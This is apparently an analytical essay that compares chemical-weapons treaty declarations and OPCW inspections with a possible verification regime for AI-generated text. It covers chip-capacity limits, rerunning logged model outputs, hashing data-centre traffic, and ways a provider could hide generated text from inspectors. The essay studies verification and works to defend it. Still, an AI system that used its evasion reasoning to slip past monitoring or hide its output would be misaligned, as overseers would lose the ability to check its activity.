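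For 2023, States Parties reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between them, of which 807 were above the threshold (OPCW, 2025). The two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of those 807 transfers (70%), and the disagreements involved 89 States Parties. For 2022, the figures disagreed for 592 of 835 transfers (71%) (OPCW, 2024).

The causes of mismatched trade figures listed in the OPCW's handbook are all ordinary mistakes, gaps in national law or differences in method. Some national authorities lack the legal power to collect all the data, and some traders and customs officers do not know the rules. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments report it in different years. A trader and the final buyer may both report the same import. One government may name the country that dispatched the goods, while another names the country that made them.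 States Parties agreed in 2008 to use the country of dispatch, but that guideline is voluntary.

Chemical names can cause reporting errors too. Diethyl phosphite and dimethyl phosphite are different Schedule 3 chemicals, and a clerk can easily pick the wrong one. A widely traded flame retardant is a mixture of two Schedule 2 chemicals with its own registry number, so an importer may report the mixture while the exporter reports its ingredients. Commas can also be misread, because "5,001 tonnes" means about five thousand tonnes in some countries and about five in others.

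To resolve a mismatch, a national authority first rechecks its own figures and looks for patterns in earlier letters. It can then compare its data with customs or licensing records, go back to the companies and contact the other government. Contacting the other government does not always help, because some countries' laws forbid sharing data about companies' trade. If the mismatch remains, the authority tells the Secretariat and may look for traders who have not reported.

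A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that anyone has diverted a chemical, and with more than 500 mismatches a year, one caused by diversion would be hard to pick out. Matching figures are better evidence, because if Britain and Germany separately report 15 tonnes, that amount probably left one country and arrived in the other.

The figures agree much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals, for which both governments must notify the OPCW before each transfer. Both governments had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. This is encouraging for a system that reports each transfer, but 29 transfers are very few to keep track of.

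### Who files, and when

Many governments file late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 States Parties that met the 31 March 2026 deadline for 2025 declarations, including six with nothing to declare. For 2024 declarations, 76 met the deadline and 101 had filed by the end of March 2026, including 11 with nothing to declare. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

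About 90 of the Convention's 193 States Parties filed no declaration for 2024. Most probably had nothing to report, but the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) points out that the treaty does not require a country to say so. A missing declaration can therefore mean either that a country had nothing to declare or that it failed to file. During 2024, the Secretariat had to ask eight governments whether they still had anything to declare, because they had declared activities for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023.

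Punctuality has improved since the early years. The number of governments filing late, excluding those with nothing to declare, peaked at 48 for 2003, fell to eight for 2018 and rose to 20 for 2023. Half of those 20 were more than 30 days late. Governments are more punctual in declaring planned activities. Of the 39 that declared plans for Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites for 2025, 37 filed on time, as did 21 of the 23 that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities. China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan all met the March 2026 deadline, so late filing is mainly a problem in countries with smaller chemical industries. The same pattern would probably be tolerable in a scheme for generated text, since a handful of countries host most of the large AI providers.

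A declaration submitted on time can still be incomplete. According to the OPCW, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. In three cases, they travelled to a site that was not subject to inspection and was listed only because of an error in its declaration. Governments also sometimes discover a plant that should have been submitting declarations for years.

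### The same form for an AI provider

Suppose an AI provider has one data centre with 10,000 chips and sells access to a single model. In a year, the model writes 40 trillion tokens. The provider delivers 36 trillion to customers, including 15 trillion to customers abroad, and generates the other 4 trillion to train its own models. A filter keeps a tenth of the 4 trillion, and the provider trains three models on that tenth, with two passes for each model. It also buys a dataset of 100 billion tokens that a foreign provider's model wrote.

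| Item | Thiodiglycol factory | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Factory address | Data centre address |
| Plant | Building number; one chemical or several | Group of chips; nearly always several uses |
| Material | Name, formula, registry number | Model name, version and size |
| Capacity | 200 tonnes a year | Depends on the model and how well it uses the chips |
| Produced | 50.0 tonnes | 40.0 trillion tokens written |
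| Processed | 20.0 tonnes | 4.00 trillion tokens filtered |
| Consumed | None | 2.40 trillion tokens trained on |
| Imported | None | 0.100 trillion tokens |
| Exported | 15.0 tonnes | 15.0 trillion tokens |
| Purposes | Ink, domestic sale, export | Customer use, own training |

The first rows are easy to fill in, although a large provider would need many copies of them because it moves work between data centres from minute to minute. A model is harder to identify than a chemical such as thiodiglycol, which has the same formula whoever makes it. A provider may update a model every few weeks without changing its name, or run dozens of customised versions at once.

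Production is the easiest quantity to report because providers already meter it for billing, but the meter may not cover everything. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model at once. The provider may never store the text or bill anyone for it. The Convention's rule on chemicals that form and disappear within one process fits this case well. By the same logic, a provider would have to count such text because the provider could have saved it. The provider could calculate the amount from its training records.

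The chemical rules on processing do not apply to companies that only repackage or distribute a chemical. A text treaty with the same exemption would leave out firms that resell access to other companies' models, including proxy services like those in the campaigns against Claude. The Convention also does not require a declaration from a site that only imports and exports a Schedule 2 chemical, although the amounts count toward the national totals. Under the same rule, a broker who trades in generated datasets would not have to file a declaration, but the amounts traded would still be counted nationally.

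The provider reported consuming 2.4 trillion tokens in training, although it had kept only 400 billion after filtering, because it used each token six times. The Secretariat would question a factory that reported consuming six times as much of a chemical as it had. For text, such a figure is normal, but it can't be used to work out how much the provider has left.

Export and import figures for text would constantly disagree. The 2008 guidelines define an export as the physical movement of a chemical out of a country. If the same definition applied to text, an American company that answers a customer in Berlin from a data centre in Finland would be exporting from Finland. The company can log this, but the customer usually doesn't know where the answer came from and would report an import from the United States. Text would avoid some of the problems with chemicals. It arrives almost immediately,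 so it would rarely be exported in one year and imported in the next, as a chemical shipped in December can be. A provider and its customer can also work from the same electronic invoice.

Purpose matters most to a treaty, but the provider knows the purpose only of the 4 trillion tokens it generated for itself. It can report that it sold the rest to customers, as the factory can report that it sold 10 tonnes to a dye maker. The Convention asks the factory to specify the buyer's final products only "if possible", so it already allows for some gaps in what the factory knows. But the factory is better placed than the provider to fill those gaps, because it ships to a few customers whose trade it knows and thiodiglycol has a limited number of uses. It is a separate question whether the provider could learn from its logs what its customers do not tell it.

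The timetable is slow for software. A dataset that a model wrote in January 2025 would first appear in the declaration of 2025 output, due in March 2026. By then the developer could have trained and released several models with it. Advance declarations would help if their forecasts were reliable. A company must give five days' notice before exceeding its forecast, so a fast-growing AI provider would have to send notices all year. It could avoid this by forecasting far more than it expected to write, since the rules require no notice when output falls short. A chemical company can do the same, but a forecast well above its plant's declared capacity would look strange.

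The Convention requires declared quantities to be rounded to three figures. With that rounding, Google's estimated output of 4.2 quadrillion tokens a year could be off by up to 5 trillion tokens in either direction.

### What the chips could have written

An inspector can use a plant's capacity to work out how much it could be making beyond what it declares. The factory could make 200 tonnes and declared 50, so it could have made 150 more. For an AI provider, the same comparison is the closest equivalent to a material balance, because chips can perform a limited number of operations per day and each token requires a certain number of them.

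The rule of thumb of 2 × N operations per token reflects roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so N should count only these active parameters. This gives

tokens per day = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed × 86,400 ÷ (2 × N)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose the provider's 10,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and average 30% of it, and its model has 100 billion active parameters. The chips perform 3 × 10^18 useful operations a second and each token takes 2 × 10^11, so the provider can write 15 million tokens a second, or about 1.3 trillion a day.

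This figure assumes that all the chips spend the whole day generating text, with none training models or processing customers' prompts. The formula also omits the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which becomes considerable in long documents. A peak speed of 10^15 operations per second is about right for an NVIDIA H100, a chip announced in 2022, when it works with 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and newer chips are several times faster again.

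The 30% figure is probably too high for writing. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time, which makes good use of the chips, but it writes an answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Providers reduce the waste by writing answers for many customers at once, but the share of peak speed can still be low. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips writes 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. That is about 7% of peak if the model has 32 billion active parameters, as earlier Kimi K2 models did, and each chip can do 5 × 10^15 operations a second.

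The table gives the daily maximum for the same 10,000 chips with other models and other shares of peak speed.

| Active parameters | At 30% of peak | At 10% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 13 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 30 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.72 trillion |
| 100 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.43 trillion | 0.22 trillion |
| 300 billion | 0.43 trillion | 0.14 trillion | 0.07 trillion |

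The largest entry is about 180 times the smallest, though the chips are the same throughout. An inspector who has counted the chips correctly still needs to know which model ran on them and how efficiently, and both can change overnight. A provider could declare its large model but spend part of the day running a small one that writes ten times as fast. Software improvements also raise the limit without new chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which wastes less time on memory.

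An honest provider's declared output will also be far below the maximum, because most of the work is reading. At 30% of peak, the provider's chips could handle about 473 trillion tokens a year. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, and if customers send eight tokens for each one they receive, the provider reads 320 trillion tokens and writes 40 trillion. That leaves 113 trillion tokens of capacity unaccounted for, about 60 times the generated part of Nemotron-CC, the largest of the public datasets discussed above. If the chips averaged 23% of peak instead of 30%, the declared work would account for all of their capacity. An inspector would therefore need an independent and quite precise measurement of the chips' average utilization.

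The reading figure needs checking as well. A provider that wanted to hide text could overstate how much it read and understate how much it wrote. It would have to add more than one token of reading for each token of writing it hid, since writing uses the chips less efficiently, but the gap between the amounts read and written is large enough that this hardly matters. Providers also save and reuse the results of reading repeated prompts, so many tokens billed as input take almost no computation. Measuring electricity use would not solve this, because it gives only a rough idea of how busy the chips were and does not separate reading, writing and training.

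Even if better instruments solved all these problems and left an error of only 1% of the maximum, that error would be about 4.7 trillion tokens a year. This is two and a half times the generated part of Nemotron-CC and roughly 150 times what the three campaigns against Claude may have collected. It is also what 100 of the 10,000 chips could generate in a year, so an inspector would have to account for more than 99% of the chips. For the thiodiglycol factory, a 1% error is half a tonne, which is half the declaration threshold.

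The provider's own count can still be accurate, because software can count tokens more exactly than any gauge can measure solvent. But the provider controls the software, and the independent check is hundreds or thousands of times too coarse to detect a small dataset.

### Copies leave no shortfall

A perfect count of new text would still miss most of what happens to it afterwards. For the factory, a simple sum gives the amount in the tank:

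closing stock = opening stock + produced + bought in − processed − consumed − sold or exported

With no opening stock, this is 50 − 20 − 25 = 5 tonnes. If an inspector finds only 3 tonnes in the tank, the company has to explain where the other 2 tonnes went. The method depends on the subtractions, which work because exporting thiodiglycol to Germany removes it from Britain and turning it into mustard agent uses it up.

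For text, all those subtractions drop out, because selling, filtering and training leave the provider's own copy intact. The sum becomes

closing stock = opening stock + written + received − deleted

The provider in the example generated 40 trillion tokens and delivered 36 trillion, but could still hold all 40 trillion at the end of the year. If an employee gives a rival a copy of the training data, nothing is missing. The amount of text in existence also doesn't have to match the amount generated, because ten developers can each hold a copy of the same trillion tokens, which a model generated only once.

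Copying also makes comparing exports with imports less useful. When two governments report the same figure for a shipment of thiodiglycol, that is reasonable evidence that the cargo arrived and that nobody took any on the way. When a provider and its customer both report a transfer of a billion tokens, their figures confirm only the delivery, because either could have passed on another copy without changing them. Text might therefore produce far fewer mismatches than the 70% that the OPCW finds in chemical trade and still be much harder to trace.

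Copies are also easy to hide. A token of plain English text takes up about four bytes, so a trillion tokens need about 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The 400 billion tokens the provider kept after filtering need about 1.6 terabytes. By comparison, the factory's last 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol would fill about twenty large drums.

Deletion is the only remaining way to reduce a declared total of AI-generated text, and nobody can verify it. By contrast, the OPCW reports that by the end of 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes of chemical weapons that eight countries had declared in the most serious category. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants during operation, used monitoring equipment and checked the paperwork. Each tonne of agent they saw destroyed reduced the declared stockpile by a tonne.

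Inspectors could watch a technician shred a hard drive in the same way, but they could not know whether the drive held the only copy of the text. If the developer still had the model and the prompts, it could also generate an equivalent dataset. Deleting the text after training would not remove what the new model had learned from it.

A new treaty would also have to deal with the large amount of text that already exists. The Convention requires each State Party, when it joins, to declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946. Such a declaration can be checked against the buildings, contaminated soil and former employees that old factories leave behind, but there would be very little evidence to show that a developer had left an old dataset off its first declaration.

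The chip calculation can still set an upper limit on how much new text a site could have generated, which is useful when the site has few chips and the suspected dataset is large. A site with 100 chips like those in the example, running the 100-billion-parameter model at full peak speed, could have generated only about 1.3 trillion tokens last month. An inspector who had counted the chips and confirmed which model they ran could therefore say with some confidence that the site did not generate 10 trillion tokens in that month. The site might still hold that many, since it could have copied them from elsewhere in under a day over a fast network connection.

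## Routine inspections of chemical plants

The British thiodiglycol factory is open to routine inspection because it made more than 10 tonnes. Inspectors can trace on site the 15 tonnes not accounted for in its declaration. Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check that it is not making or holding Schedule 1 chemicals such as mustard agent, that the quantities it handled match its declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a prohibited use.

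A new site should get its first inspection within a year of its initial declaration. During that visit, inspectors judge the site's risk from the toxicity of its chemicals, the stocks of those chemicals and their ingredients, the plant's capacity, and how easily the company could convert the equipment to make a poison or fill containers with it. Their judgement helps determine how often the OPCW returns. The OPCW may not inspect a site more than twice a year, and it must time its visits so that the company cannot predict them.

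### From the phone call to the report

If the Secretariat picks the thiodiglycol factory for a return visit, it must notify Britain at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive. The national authority immediately telephones the company, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for firms that expect an inspection. Two days is long enough to gather records and find the right staff, but probably too short to dismantle a production line and clean up after it.

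The team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, British officials check the inspectors' passports, their written mandate and the equipment in their sealed bags. Escorts from the national authority then travel with them to the factory and stay for the whole inspection. The company first gives a briefing of up to three hours, which needs to cover the basics because a declaration contains very little information about how a factory works.

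The inspectors have up to 96 hours on site, unless they and the government agree to an extension. They can follow the thiodiglycol through the plant. They start where the raw materials arrive, trace the feed lines with their valves and flow meters, look at the outside of the reaction vessels, and continue to the storage tanks and the waste treatment area. They do not operate any equipment, but they may watch the staff measure what is in a tank.

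Inspectors also typically ask to see disused plants, laboratories, fire stations and medical rooms. According to the guide, companies should expect questions about special safety features, detectors and air filters. A solvent plant has no obvious need for nerve agent antidotes or for air filters designed for chemicals far more poisonous than solvent, so the company would have to explain either one.

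The inspectors then go through the records for the previous three calendar years and the current year to date, and use them to draw up a material balance. They take the amount sold to the dye maker from invoices and the amount in the tank from a stocktake. The balance also includes waste sent off site and losses during production, and the totals rarely match exactly.

Inspectors can also check the declared 50 tonnes against purchase records. Thiodiglycol can be made by reacting ethylene oxide with hydrogen sulfide, and 50 tonnes takes about 36 tonnes of the first and 14 tonnes of the second. If the company bought 50 tonnes of ethylene oxide for the purpose, it had enough for about 69 tonnes of thiodiglycol and would have to explain what it did with the rest. To hide the extra 19 tonnes, it would need to falsify its purchase, batch, maintenance and waste records consistently, and its suppliers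 would still have their own copies of some of them.

Sampling is the most direct test for undeclared chemicals. Factory staff take the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch. The inspectors analyse them on site if they can. Their instruments separate the chemicals in a sample and identify each one by the masses of its fragments. The inspectors compare the results with an OPCW database, which held such data for 4,697 chemicals at the start of 2023. Samples leave the country only as a last resort, and go to OPCW-approved laboratories.

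The treaty requires inspectors at Schedule 2 sites to take samples, but they rarely do. The OPCW counted 11 industry inspections with sampling in 2015, six in 2019, none in 2021 or 2022, and one in 2023. Inspectors therefore nearly always rely on what they see and read at a factory to conclude that it is not making mustard agent.

The inspection team writes up its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. The company and the national authority read a draft and can point out errors or sensitive business information. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

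Inspectors sort problems into three categories. The mildest is a recommendation to give further information, for errors such as an outdated company name or the wrong number of plants. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity. The most serious is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record if missing records or locked doors prevent them from completing a material balance or confirming that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can record one without finding a weapon or even a discrepancy. An uncertainty suggests to every other State Party that the country may be breaking the treaty, and in Britain the company could face prosecution.

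### Lighter checks for bulk and unlisted chemicals

A site that makes phosgene, or one that makes only unlisted organic chemicals, gets five days' notice of a one-day inspection. The table compares the rules in the British guide and the inspection effort the OPCW reported for 2023.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
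| Maximum time on site | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past years of records | Three | Three | One | One |
| Check on quantities | Material balance | Material balance | Material balance | Total production |
| Inspector days per inspection, 2023 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The 24-hour notice period for Schedule 1 inspections ends when the inspectors arrive in the country, while the notice period for the other categories ends when they reach the site.

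Inspectors at other chemical production facilities check production only as a total, because these sites have no listed chemical to track. They also look for signs that the company has converted its equipment to make weapons or is preparing to. They have one day, which is not much time for that, particularly at a large site whose processes they have never seen.

### What companies can keep to themselves

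A chemical company has good reasons to dislike routine inspections. Inspectors see its equipment, and the sales invoices they need for a material balance can reveal its customers and prices.

For Schedule 2 sites, the OPCW and the government normally sign a facility agreement within 90 days of the first inspection. The agreement sets out how often inspectors will come, how thorough they will be and what procedures they will follow, so the two sides settle most arguments about access before the next inspection. Schedule 3 sites and other facilities have no such agreement unless the government asks for one.

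During a visit, the company can use managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see while still letting them do their job. It may cover equipment with a sheet, log off computers, clear unrelated papers from an office or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. Under a version called random selective access, the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many, and the company may black out unrelated details in the documents. The company doesn't know in advance which one they will choose, so it can't prepare a clean one to show them.

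The British guide warns firms to use managed access sparingly, because a company that covers everything will look as if it has something to hide. A company that uses managed access must still demonstrate that it is complying. It can refuse to show inspectors a particular vessel, but then it has to satisfy them another way, or they may record an uncertainty.

Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and OPCW staff may see commercial secrets only if their work requires it. The company has a say in how secret the report should be. Before the team leaves, the national authority checks that the inspectors have erased their computers and are taking no documents without permission. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the country's chemical weapons law is a crime.

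Industry could accept routine inspections because inspectors mostly don't need the information that competitors want. Inspectors need weights, chemical names and a look at the outside of the reaction vessels. Their reports include few of the temperatures, catalysts and yields that would be more useful to a competitor. Companies had also helped to shape the rules.

The treaty's trade rules gave companies another reason to support it. Since 2000, States Parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, so a company whose government stayed outside would lose its customers in member countries. Inspections are also a light burden for most firms. The British guide says that Schedule 2 sites in the UK are inspected every three to four years on average.

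### How the OPCW chooses which factories to visit

Other chemical production facilities are by far the largest group, with 4,356 sites open to inspection at the end of 2023. The Convention requires the Secretariat to choose among them at random, weighting the choice by geography, what it knows about each site and proposals from governments. Governments have not agreed on how to use these proposals, so the Secretariat uses an interim method that leaves the proposals out. The current version of that method comes from the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) and took effect in 2012.

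The method gives each site a relevance score, known as A15:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The count itself |
| M | Yearly production of the site | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000; 1 for 10,000 or more |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Any plant making chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 1 if none; 7 if at least one |
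| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if none in ten years; otherwise the number of years divided by 10 |

The Secretariat sets G by the trade category of the site's products. In 2011 it adjusted the values to fit what inspectors had found on earlier visits. Pesticides and medicines get a 7, most plastics a 3, and simple hydrocarbons, dyes and soaps a 1.

For example, a site might have four plants, one of which makes phosphorus compounds, and produce 5,000 tonnes a year. Its products fall in the middle category, and nobody has inspected it. Four to the power of 1.5 is 8, so the site scores 8 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 504. A site with a single plant that makes ten times as much, 50,000 tonnes of a simple hydrocarbon, and has also never been inspected scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

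If the first site increased production to 50,000 tonnes and changed nothing else, its score would fall from 504 to 168, because the highest production band counts for less than the middle one. The 2011 note does not explain this. It is probably because very large plants tend to make one product continuously in dedicated equipment, whereas medium-sized plants more often switch between products. Volume determines whether a site is on the list. Above the threshold, the OPCW does not treat volume as a measure of risk and gives much more weight to what the site makes and how many plants it has. This is a reason not to rank AI providers by the number of tokens they generate.

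The score affects the draw mainly by sorting sites into pools. Each year the Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected sites and divides them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites already inspected go into a fourth pool, from which the Secretariat draws a separate quota of repeat visits. Of the remaining inspections, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The lower pools get small shares to deter cheating at sites that would otherwise never be chosen.

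Within a pool, a country's chance of being drawn depends on two point totals. The first is 1 + √n/2, where n is the number of its sites in the pool. The second replaces n with the sum of those sites' scores. The Secretariat calculates the country's share of all countries' points for each total and averages the two shares to get the country's chance. It then divides the part from the first share equally among the country's sites and the part from the second in proportion to their scores.

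The square root spreads inspections across countries. A country with 4 sites in a pool gets 2 points in the first set, and one with 400 sites gets 11. The second country has 100 times as many sites but only 5.5 times as many points, so each site in the first country is about 18 times as likely to be chosen on this half of the calculation.

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives median scores for the 2022 draw of 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, so the pools do separate the sites. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of those open to inspection and received 40% of the planned visits. Their share of visits was 37% a year earlier, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022). In 2011, the Secretariat had predicted 54%. The shortfall may partly reflect success, because inspectors have already visited many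 of the high-scoring sites, which moved them out of pool A.

Both reviews also found that a site's score has little or no effect on its chance of being drawn from its pool. In 2022, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A but 25% of the sites chosen from it. Low-scoring sites can be in the top pool because the Secretariat ranks each country's sites separately, so even a country with only simple plants has a top third. Many of these sites are probably in countries with small chemical industries, where the square root gives each site a better chance of selection, so geographic balance makes it harder to target high-scoring sites.

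The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other facilities together, the limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, and each site becomes less likely to be inspected as more are added. In 2022, four countries had between 50 and 350 uninspected sites in each of the three pools, so the country with the most had about a thousand. Inspecting each of those once would take about 50 years, even if all 20 yearly inspections went to new sites. Three-quarters of the countries with sites open to inspection had few or no uninspected sites left. A similar limit would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, since most large providers are in a few countries.

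### How often inspectors come and what they find

The OPCW gives the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2023 and the number of inspections that year. Dividing the first by the second gives the average interval between visits in years.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2023 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 226 | 49 | 4.6 years |
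| Schedule 3 | 362 | 8 | 45 years |
| Other facilities | 4,356 | 128 | 34 years |
| All | 4,972 | 196 | 25 years |

The OPCW reports a total of 5,152 sites, but its figures for the four types add up to 4,972. The interval between inspections for Schedule 3 sites is slightly longer than in a normal year because two planned inspections did not take place. Some sites fall under more than one set of rules, and an inspection under one set makes another inspection less likely.

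The average time between inspections does not show the effect of the scoring. If other facilities scoring 100 or more received 40% of the 128 inspections, as in the 2022 plan, each could expect a visit about every 19 years, and the rest about every 44 years.

These intervals give a rough estimate of how likely inspectors are to visit while they could still uncover something a company hid in one year's records. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors read three years back, so a visit in that year or any of the next three could uncover it. At the 2023 rate, and assuming each year's selection is independent, the chance of at least one visit in those four years is about 62%. At other facilities, inspectors read only one year back, so the visit would have to come in that year or the next, and the chance is about 6%. Both figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the inspectors would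 still have to notice the problem.

The number of inspections has not returned to its pre-pandemic level. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections, or about 170 a year since the treaty entered into force.

The two-year budget that the OPCW (2025) adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India's statement on the budget, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, described 241 as a return to the previous level, not an increase. The budget allocates €34.2 million of the 2027 total of €82.0 million to verification, but the 2027 amounts were preliminary, and States Parties were to reassess them during 2026.

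By then the OPCW was short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026) put the unpaid amount at about €20 million and quoted Dallafior as saying that the pause would allow a review of the plans for 2027. The 241 inspections approved for 2027 were therefore in doubt at the end of November 2026. An inspection system funded by yearly contributions can shrink quickly when one large member pays late, even if no government objects to the inspections.

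Inspectors mostly find poor paperwork. In 2023, they recommended that further information be provided after 116 of the 196 inspections (59%). They recorded issues requiring further attention in ten cases and recorded no uncertainties. Two other facilities turned out not to be open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations.

According to the UK government, issues like the ten more serious cases usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, and the OPCW inspected only 57 of those in 2023. If all ten arose there, inspectors found an undeclared activity, a badly wrong quantity or something comparable on more than one in six of those visits. Inspections evidently correct declarations that would otherwise stay wrong.

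None of the 2023 findings points to a weapons programme. This is consistent with full compliance, but also with a few companies violating the treaty at sites that were not inspected. The result is fairly good evidence of compliance at Schedule 2 sites, where visits are frequent and inspectors can trace each tonne through the records. It is much weaker evidence for the other facilities, since 97% of them had no inspection that year.

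## Inspecting an AI provider: whether text reveals its purpose

An inspector at a data centre would check that no undeclared model is running on the chips, much as a chemical inspector searches for Schedule 1 chemicals. Researchers have developed fairly good methods for this since 2025, and the same methods help confirm declared quantities. Diversion is much harder to check, because text does not show what its owner will use it for.

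### Rerunning a sample of answers

The provider in the earlier example declared 40 trillion written tokens. To let inspectors test that figure, it would keep a log of every request, with the prompt, the answer, the version of the model, the settings and the random seed. A model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

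total for a token = its score + temperature × its random number

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The seed is the starting value the software uses to generate the random numbers, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers again.

Inspectors would pick records at random and test them on a computer they trust, using the declared model. That computer reads the prompt and the logged answer in one pass, without generating the answer again, and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a logged token a score of zero if it matches that pick. Otherwise, the score is the amount by which the token fell short of being picked. The inspectors average these scores over many tokens and compare the result with the average for honest runs.

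Even an honest provider's log will not match a rerun perfectly. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even with random choice switched off. Sharing the seed and checking each token separately avoids most of these mismatches. In their own tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

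The method was tested on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 300 tokens of output, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper copy whose parameters had been rounded to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, a small change in temperature was hard to detect when the honest records came from several types of chip, but not when the inspectors used the same hardware as the provider. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a rounded copy of the right one. However, the leading commercial models are much larger than these three, and the tests did not cover speculative decoding.

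Providers could also make their answers exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that forcing a chip to add numbers in a fixed order for every token slows it down, because it loses much of its ability to work in parallel. The paper instead proposes generating text normally, rechecking the tokens and redoing any that differ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has since released software that gives repeatable results, supposedly with very little loss of speed.

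Rerunning the model takes less time than the original run because a model reads text faster than it writes it, typically by a factor of 3 to 10, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes doing the checks on a separate server so that the provider's own machines can run at full speed. The main alternative is a mathematical proof that the provider ran the model correctly. Inspectors would then not need to rerun the model, but generating such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for small models.

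Inspectors need to rerun only a sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors rerun k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, rerunning 3,200 records is enough to detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

For the provider in the example, 0.1% of the written text is 40 billion tokens, more than the three campaigns against Claude may have collected. If each record has 2,000 written tokens and 16,000 prompt tokens, rerunning 3,200 records means reading about 58 million tokens. Eight of the provider's chips could do that in under an hour and a half. To find false records covering only 5 million tokens, the size of s1K, inspectors would have to rerun about 26 million records. That would occupy all 10,000 chips for eight and a half hours, or 0.1% of the year. Rerunning records is far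 more precise than the ceiling calculated from the chips' capacity, but it tests only whether the logged answers are genuine, not whether the log is complete.

### Text that is missing from the log

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the traffic in both directions. A hash is a short string that changes if any part of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the provider would store the traffic. When inspectors later asked for the data behind a hash, the provider would have to produce data that gives the same hash, so it could not rewrite its log. If an answer were missing from the log, the provider would have no data to match the hash of that traffic.

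Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters send each side a copy of the light signal, so the provider can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are unaltered. The device also overwrites spare fields in each data packet and evens out the packets' timing, because a provider could hide messages in either. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the full design on real hardware.

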